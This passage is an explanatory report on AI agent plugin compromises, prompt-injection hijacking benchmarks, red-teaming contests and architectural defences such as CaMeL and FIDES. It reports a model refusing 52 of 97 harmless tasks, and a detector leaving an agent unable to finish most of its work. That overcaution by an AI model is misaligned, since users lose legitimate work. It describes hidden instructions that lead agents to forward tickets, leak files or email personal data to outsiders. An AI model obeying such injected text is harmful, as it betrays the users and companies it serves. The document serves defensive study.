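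A signature shows where a package came from, but not whether it is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed his own malware. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, which ties publishing to a project's normal release process, would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. That seems too confident, because the compromised scanner was running inside the build system and might have given the attackers another way to publish. Dholakia and Jaff are adopting the scheme and also moving scans and publishing into separate environments.

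A list of approved plugins works against impostors if someone checks each plugin with the company whose name it uses. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so asking the company would have exposed the fake. The list wouldn't have kept out LiteLLM or Drift, because both were genuine products.

The application stores a hash of each description and asks for approval again when the description changes. The reviewer has to see the full text, including parts that the normal interface hides. Comparing hashes wouldn't have caught AIR's skill, because the skill's own text stayed the same, so a reviewer should reject any skill that fetches instructions from elsewhere or keep a fixed copy of those instructions.

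Isolation has to cover both code and descriptions. If a plugin runs in a container that holds no other credentials and can contact only the services it needs, malware like LiteLLM's can steal little. The same container wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because the blind copies were part of emails that the plugin had permission to send. To isolate descriptions, the application can load only the tools a task needs. A canteen plugin's description can't redirect email if the application never loads it alongside the email tool.

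Revoking stolen tokens limits the damage only if someone notices the theft in time. A company needs a list of every token that each plugin holds and an alert for unusual use, such as a chatbot integration that suddenly downloads thousands of support records. Wiz reports that Drift's customers were advised to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, which is slow work for a company without such a list.

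### What is new about plugins

Lock files, cooldowns, signed releases, separate build environments and quick revocation are ordinary software supply-chain practices that predate AI agents, and they address most of what went wrong at LiteLLM and Salesloft. A company that already applies them to its other software mainly has to extend them to plugins. That may take effort, because developers often install plugins without telling the security team.

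Plugin descriptions need more than a conventional code review, which may treat them as documentation. They serve as instructions to the model, so a harmful description can take effect without any of the plugin's code running. Wang and colleagues suggest automatically removing suspicious commands from descriptions. This is hard to do reliably because legitimate descriptions can also contain commands, such as an instruction to consult the staff directory.

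Plugins also need to be reviewed together, because the effect of a plugin's description depends on which other tools are connected. A sentence about routing email may look reasonable in a mail plugin but absurd in a canteen plugin. Before adding a plugin, the helpdesk's reviewer should read its descriptions alongside those already in use and ask why any of them mentions another supplier's tool. The reviewer should then try some everyday requests with test accounts and compare the arguments of every tool call with the request.

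## Testing how often agents are hijacked

A few trial requests can expose a bad plugin, but measuring how often hostile text takes over an agent requires many more. Researchers build a simulated workplace and attack the agent there hundreds or thousands of times. An attack counts as a hijacking when the agent carries out instructions that the attacker hid in the agent's data.

A test of the helpdesk assistant could use a fake mailbox and a fake ticket system. For the legitimate task, an employee might ask the assistant to summarise her three open tickets. One ticket contains a hidden instruction to email a password-reset ticket to an outside address, which is the injected goal. When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the final state of both systems. The attack has succeeded if the outbox contains that email. The code also checks whether the summary covers all three tickets.

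### The design of AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that researchers still use. It simulates four environments, each with a set of user tasks, which are requests from the legitimate user, and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations |
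|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In Workspace, for example, the user may ask how many appointments she has today, while the attacker wants the agent to send him a security code. The simulated data has placeholders in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the test inserts the attack there. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which helps the designers put the attack in data that the agent will read. If the attack were in an email that the agent never opened, the agent would seem to have resisted it.

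Debenedetti and colleagues check the results with code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model judging the results. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo now has over 900 combinations. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't do the task when asked directly, its failure to do it under attack doesn't show that it resisted the injection.

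### Why one number isn't enough

AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Task completion without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Task completion under attack is the share of combinations in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- Attack success rate is the share of combinations in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

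These four invented agents show what each figure misses:

| Agent | Completion without attack | Completion under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops when it sees anything suspicious | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows every instruction it reads | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Ignores attacks and finishes the job | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Judged by attack success rate alone, the first agent is as good as the last. Task completion without an attack doesn't distinguish the last three agents, and task completion under attack doesn't distinguish an agent that stops from one that gives away the company's data. Results close to those in the second row occur in practice. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an agent that finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one attack because a detector threw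 out the emails and documents it needed.

The first AgentDojo scores, from 2024, are now out of date. Models completed less than 66% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it.

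Success rates varied widely around the averages. Against GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. One travel attack, which required both an expensive hotel booking and an email with the user's personal details, never succeeded in full. Addressing the model and the user by their correct names in the attack text raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%.

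### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, repeated the test with new attacks on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous October. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team developed new attacks on a random selection of Workspace tasks and tested them on other tasks that it had held back. The strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, a result that can't come from tailoring the attack to a particular task. The attacks also worked in the other three environments.

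Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% mostly reflected how well it handled attacks that were already public. A fixed test set is still useful for checking that a new version hasn't become vulnerable to an old attack. But its result is only a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. The 81% is also a minimum, since another team might have found a stronger attack.

Adding more attacks to the set may not help much. In the study that Help Net Security reports, researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. Against three unfamiliar attacks, the copy trained on the larger set did worse. At its worst, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

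The researchers think this happened partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. One tool could pass its own variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. If a supplier says it has tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks, a company should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

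### Public competitions

In a competition, people invent new attacks and adapt them to each model. The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions for attacks on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second.

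| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge (2025) | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The two contests counted different things as successful attacks, so the similar percentages in the last row don't mean that agents were equally secure in both. The first counted any violation of the agent's rules, including those a participant caused by typing to the agent directly. The second counted only attacks made through hidden instructions, and in nearly every scenario the agent also had to give its user an answer that concealed the attack.

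The first contest's main published rates use yet another denominator, the number of user sessions. On that basis, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. For the helpdesk, this suggests that a stranger's email may be a more effective route of attack than the chat window.

In the second contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude and in all 37 for Gemini. They hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

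Participants had advantages that a stranger emailing the helpdesk would lack. They could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, and the organisers asked suppliers to turn off their protective filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

The requirement to hide the attack, however, lowers the measured success rate to 8.5%. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the check on the final answer. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered would have succeeded about twice as often.

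After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude. Someone who builds a test from attacks on a weak model may therefore learn almost nothing about a strong one. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, so a single trial is an unreliable measure of an attack.

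*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another contest, based on AgentDojo tasks, with a stricter definition of success. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas automated attacks needed it to complete only the attacker's. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

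### Results from the developers

With most major models, AI companies publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection across coding, computer use and browsing.

The table below combines test results from several sources. For Claude Opus 4.5, the Gray Swan benchmark results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser results come from Anthropic's own test. The Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card, which covers both Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Opus 5 browser result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

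| Model and date | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | Same | 100 | 63% |
| | Browser, no added safeguards | Up to 100 per environment, each counted separately | 8.0% |
| | Browser, improved safeguards | Same | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
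| | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

These rows don't form a ranking because the tests use different measures and settings. Opus 4.5 scored 63% in one test and 8.0% in another, though both allowed the attacker up to 100 attempts. The first figure is the chance that at least one attempt works, while the second is the share of all attempts that work. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but was usually hijacked eventually when it operated a graphical interface. The most relevant row for a company is the one closest to its own use. The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is fairer because both results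 come from one benchmark with the same number of attempts.

A 0% attack success rate in 129 browser scenarios is impressive but doesn't prove immunity. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers choose them.

More recently, on 7 October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The second score implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. This is a second-hand account of OpenAI's own test, and the scores can't be compared with the Gray Swan results.

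In December 2026, the outside tester Gray Swan found that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, was the most vulnerable at 94.3%.

Argon's 2.3% isn't reliably comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, because the attacks may have changed between the two tests. In the December results, Google's two models did better than Anthropic's current ones.

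### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each hostile email has an independent 2% chance of hijacking the helpdesk assistant, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

This is why any success rate has to be reported with the number of attempts. If the 2.9% for GPT-6 Sol is a rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 35% of the time. If it is the rate after many attempts, the model is much more secure.

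Real attempts are seldom independent. For several tests, the next table shows the single-attempt rate, the result that independence would predict from it, and the measured result. Only the last two columns of each row are comparable.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
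| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, probably because each single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases. If attacks work 4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average is 2%. After 50 attempts per scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 43.5% of scenarios, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

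Repeating the same text also adds less than the formula assumes. Some researchers test models at temperature zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next token each time, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses this setting for 13 models on AgentDojo.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because his chance of success rises as he learns. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for most of their contest, but the totals for some models jumped when participants discovered a template that worked widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The defender can also react. If the helpdesk blocks a sender after the third suspicious email, the attacker can't send the other 47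 from that address.

### Realism, saturation and independence of the tester

Simulated offices are much smaller and tidier than real ones, which could raise or lower the measured hijacking rates. In the second Gray Swan contest, the coding scenarios used records of real agents at work, and attacks succeeded less often there (2.51%) than in the tool-use scenarios (4.82%), where a language model simulated some of the tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the realistic scenarios looked more like the models' safety training.

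The security vendor PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach*, a test that uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan reports a 2.5% attack success rate for the same model, so that claim is no longer true and may never have been.

Benchmarks also become too easy, so a near-perfect score on an old test is weak evidence of security. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published on 15 July, reports that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer reveal improvement. OpenAI responded by training a model that searches for new attacks. Anthropic's card, published nine days later, reported a 20.0% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts.

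Most public safety figures come from developers testing their own models, and a developer can choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Anthropic used an outside company's benchmark to compare Opus 5 with its rivals, which makes the comparison more credible, but Anthropic still decided whether to publish the results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 models. The test items are kept private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, though AI companies sponsored its earlier contests.

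### Rates that ignore severity

An overall success rate counts every attack equally, regardless of how much harm it would do. CAISI's 57% success rate is an average over five injection tasks. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding payment for their return. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often than sending a harmless email, but would do far more damage. The average also does not show that running a malicious script was both serious and frequently successful.

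Suppose the helpdesk is choosing between two assistants and tests each with equal numbers of two attacks:

| Attack | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Open an unnecessary ticket | 10% | 0% |
| Email a personnel file to an outsider | 0% | 4% |
| Average attack success rate | 5% | 2% |

Assistant B has the lower average, but only B leaks personnel files. The company should choose A and accept the extra tickets.

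## Defences and what they cost

A company whose assistant fails such a test can make prompt injections less likely to succeed, or it can limit what the assistant can do when one succeeds. Training the model, marking untrusted text and filtering lower the chance of success, but an attack that gets through can still use every tool the assistant has. Limits enforced by ordinary code can hold even when an injection succeeds, but they also prevent some useful work.

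### Training the model to ignore injected commands

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on many examples in which a document or tool result contains an injected command. Each example includes the desired output, which completes the user's request and ignores the command, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that output more likely. Preference training adds a bad output, which obeys the command, and shifts probability from it to the good one.

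*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives early results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the easiest AgentDojo tasks:

| Version | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% | 24.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.9% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then preference-trained | 0.0% | 28.2% |

The original model failed at most of its tasks, so it may have failed at some of the attacker's tasks too. That leaves little room to show an improvement.

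According to *AgentSys* (2026), models have become more susceptible to injection as their reasoning and instruction-following have improved. The 2025 results on poisoned tool descriptions fit that pattern. But Claude Opus 5 is more capable than its predecessors and much harder to hijack, so training can apparently outweigh the tendency.

Training can also make a model refuse harmless work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, even though no attack was present. They suspect that the model associates this benchmark with attacks, in which case it would refuse less often in real use.

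### Marking untrusted text

The application can also show the model which text came from outside. Spotlighting does this by putting delimiters around untrusted text or encoding it. The helpdesk's code might place each email between two random strings and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. Sandwich prompting repeats the employee's request after the email, so that her request is the last instruction in the context.

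These methods need only a few lines of code and add little delay, but the model can still ignore the marks. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes prompting defences as low-overhead but brittle when attackers adapt their wording.

### Detectors and rare attacks

A detection classifier is a model trained to distinguish malicious text from harmless text. It scores each document before the main model reads it, and the application blocks any document that scores above a threshold. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and that the detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For a million documents, the results are:

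| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 1 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. In general, if π is the share of documents that are malicious, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate f has to fall to about 1 in 10,000, roughly the share of documents that are malicious.

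A helpdesk that reads 1,000 documents a day would get about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every ten days. Whoever checks the alarms will soon expect every one to be false. If the application blocks flagged documents automatically, an agent that reads 20 harmless documents for one request has an 18% chance of having at least one blocked.

Some filters remove only the suspicious passage from a document. Running such checks on everything takes time and can remove useful text, which *CausalArmor* calls the "over-defense dilemma". Its method runs the cleaning step only when outside text seems to have influenced a proposed action more than the user's request did.

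*The Attacker Moves Second* defeated 12 published defences by adapting its attacks to each one, and most of them failed more than 90% of the time. A supplier's near-zero attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of security unless the testers had time to study the defence and adapt their attacks to it.

### Separating the planner from the reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. The privileged model reads the employee's request and can use tools but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

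Ordinary code passes data between the quarantined model and the privileged model. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the code stores the summary under a name such as "summary-1" and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can propose showing summary-1 to the employee, and the code fills in the text only when displaying it. A command hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools.

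The quarantined model can still return a false answer. Suppose an IT employee asks the assistant to send the VPN setup guide to the address in a contractor's latest email. Hidden text in the email could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The privileged model, which never sees the address, would then send the guide to the attacker.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses this flaw. Its planning model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before each tool call.

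Suppose the contractor's email contains two hidden instructions. One is to forward recent password-reset tickets to an outsider, and the other is to give the outsider's address as the place to send documents. The request would run like this:

1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program with four steps: fetch the email, have the reading model extract an address from it, find the VPN guide, and send the guide to that address.
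2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as outside content.
3. The reading model reads the email. It can't forward any tickets, because it has no tools and may return only an email address. The hidden text does make it return the outsider's address.
4. The interpreter tags that address as derived from the email.
5. Before sending the guide, the interpreter checks the company's rule for outgoing mail. An address taken from outside content has to be on a list of known contacts. This one isn't, so the interpreter asks the employee to approve it.
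6. She doesn't recognise the address and refuses.

If she approves without looking, the outsider gets the guide. The tickets stay safe either way, because no step in the program fetches them.

The reading model's task is easier than the planning model's, so the reading model can be smaller and cheaper. Willison adds that it could run on the user's own machine, so the planning model's supplier would never receive the emails.

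The planning model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL agents could work reasonably well. The assistant can't carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps would have to come from the email. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

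### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

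R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a ticket, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a manual page, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before a tool call, ordinary code can then apply two rules. The assistant may take a consequential action, such as sending email, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. It may send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule would stop the assistant from emailing the summary to Dev, even if a hidden instruction had taken over the model.

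In an ordinary agent, reading one outside email makes the whole context untrusted, and the first rule then blocks every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the model choose one action at a time and read a variable's contents, but reading them changes the context's label.

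A quarantined model can also answer a narrow question about a variable, such as whether an email reports a VPN failure. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight categories at most three. One bit is too small to hold an instruction, so the company can let the answer determine whether the assistant opens a ticket. An attacker could still cause an unnecessary ticket but couldn't make the assistant do anything else.

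### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. AgentDojo's automatic check recorded three against FIDES with its rules on, but they reviewed these and didn't consider them real injections. With the rules off, FIDES allowed 21 attacks, about as many as a simple filter that removes the tools a task doesn't need.

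These are the shares of user tasks completed when nobody attacked. The averages give each environment equal weight.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's task completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same rules. But it is 34 points lower than that of an agent with no rules, and a company without such a defence will notice that difference first. Some of the lost tasks are ones the rules should block, such as reading a file and following its payment instructions. Others failed because GPT-4o confused variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead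 over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points.

The labels may also have made the security result better than a company would get in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it could trust data that an attacker later uses, or distrust so much that the agent fails more tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59 and let few attacks succeed. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the test, so the comparison may understate what CaMeL can do.

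Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. These are the attack success rates on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
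|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so the test can't show any benefit from adding it. If a company added CaMeL, its agent would complete fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this result that the model is immune, because people have hijacked every frontier model in large competitions.

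*INFUSE* (2026) gives less favourable results. A simplified version of CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate. Progent, which checks each tool call against a least-privilege policy, reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Of the defences added in this part of the study, only Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, measurably improved security. The simplified CaMeL left out the quarantined model and the interpreter, so its result is weak evidence against the full design, but it suggests that a company that copies only part of the design can't expect the same protection.

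### Several agents, screens and long-running work

A group of CaMeL agents can fail even when each one is secure on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinating agent, an agent that searched a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. An attacker's instruction in the database had no effect on the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator put the search results into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated them as part of a trusted request, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

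The multi-CaMeL defence sends the request and the data in separate fields. The interpreter rejects any request that contains text from a tool, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads that text. This reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but it also lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has to plan for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks without seeing any of them. Its plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models.

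*SPA* (2026) extends planning and information-flow control to agents that keep working across many requests. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry, which track whether untrusted text has influenced later actions or the arguments of a tool call.

The results for CaMeL, FIDES and their successors come from benchmarks, so they don't show how these designs perform in a working company. Advice for companies is more general. OpenAI's deployment guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits.

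### Six patterns for narrower agents

A company can often get useful protection from a simpler design if it gives up having a general-purpose assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that after a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

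| Pattern | Rule | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get his own document misclassified |
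| Dual LLM | The planning model never reads outside text, and the reading model has no tools | Falsify a summary or an extracted value |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The code removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Attack through other text that remains |

The helpdesk could use the action selector for common requests, such as opening a ticket or displaying the VPN page. For incoming mail, it could use map-reduce to sort each message into one of a fixed set of categories. A hostile email might end up in the wrong queue but couldn't affect how the assistant handles other messages.

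Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning ahead to limit an email assistant only slightly, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo supports this, since only 5% of the Workspace tasks required the agent to choose actions based on data it had read. Yet FIDES's completion rate on Workspace tasks was 16 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's. Much of that gap probably comes from the model's difficulty with variables, which better models could reduce.

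### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent and recommends allowing at most two in any session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as human approval. They resemble Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the last property is broader because it includes actions such as deleting a ticket.

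The helpdesk assistant has all three. If the company removed the assistant's access to private files, the assistant could still read strangers' mail and reply with public help pages. If the company kept that access, it could require approval for every outgoing email and ticket change. Meta also allows an agent to change which capabilities it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then turning off outside communication before it opens internal files.

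The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but it applies to one session at a time, and saved notes can carry a stranger's instruction into the next session. The company should therefore treat notes as untrustworthy input unless it knows where they came from. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says designs that satisfy the rule can still fail.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

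A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections a process can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that agents that write and run code do so in a sandbox with only the connections the task needs. If an injection leads the agent to write harmful code, that code can't reach the company's live systems, but it can still misuse any data inside the sandbox, such as by putting private figures in a chart the agent is allowed to return.

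For a research agent that browses the web, Meta recommends a sandboxed browser without stored logins. For a travel assistant that holds a customer's details, Meta suggests letting the assistant open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, because an address it composed itself could contain those details.

A list of permitted destinations is a strong defence only if an attacker can't read what the agent sends there. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the private data leaked through GitHub, which the agent had to contact to do its job. A company using the agent would also have needed to control which repositories it could write to.

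### Human approval

Approval works best when the user asked for the action and can check it easily. An employee who has just asked for an email to a contractor will probably be willing to read the draft. She can check the recipient and the attachment more easily on a desktop screen than through a voice assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

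They also advise against assuming internal email is safe. A hijacked assistant could email a colleague from a familiar address with a request to ignore a security alert or approve a payment.

Many researchers worry about approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise the same concern about tired or overloaded reviewers, and Meta mentions users who confirm a warning blindly. These are expert judgements and an anecdote, so they don't show how often people approve harmful actions or how many requests are too many.

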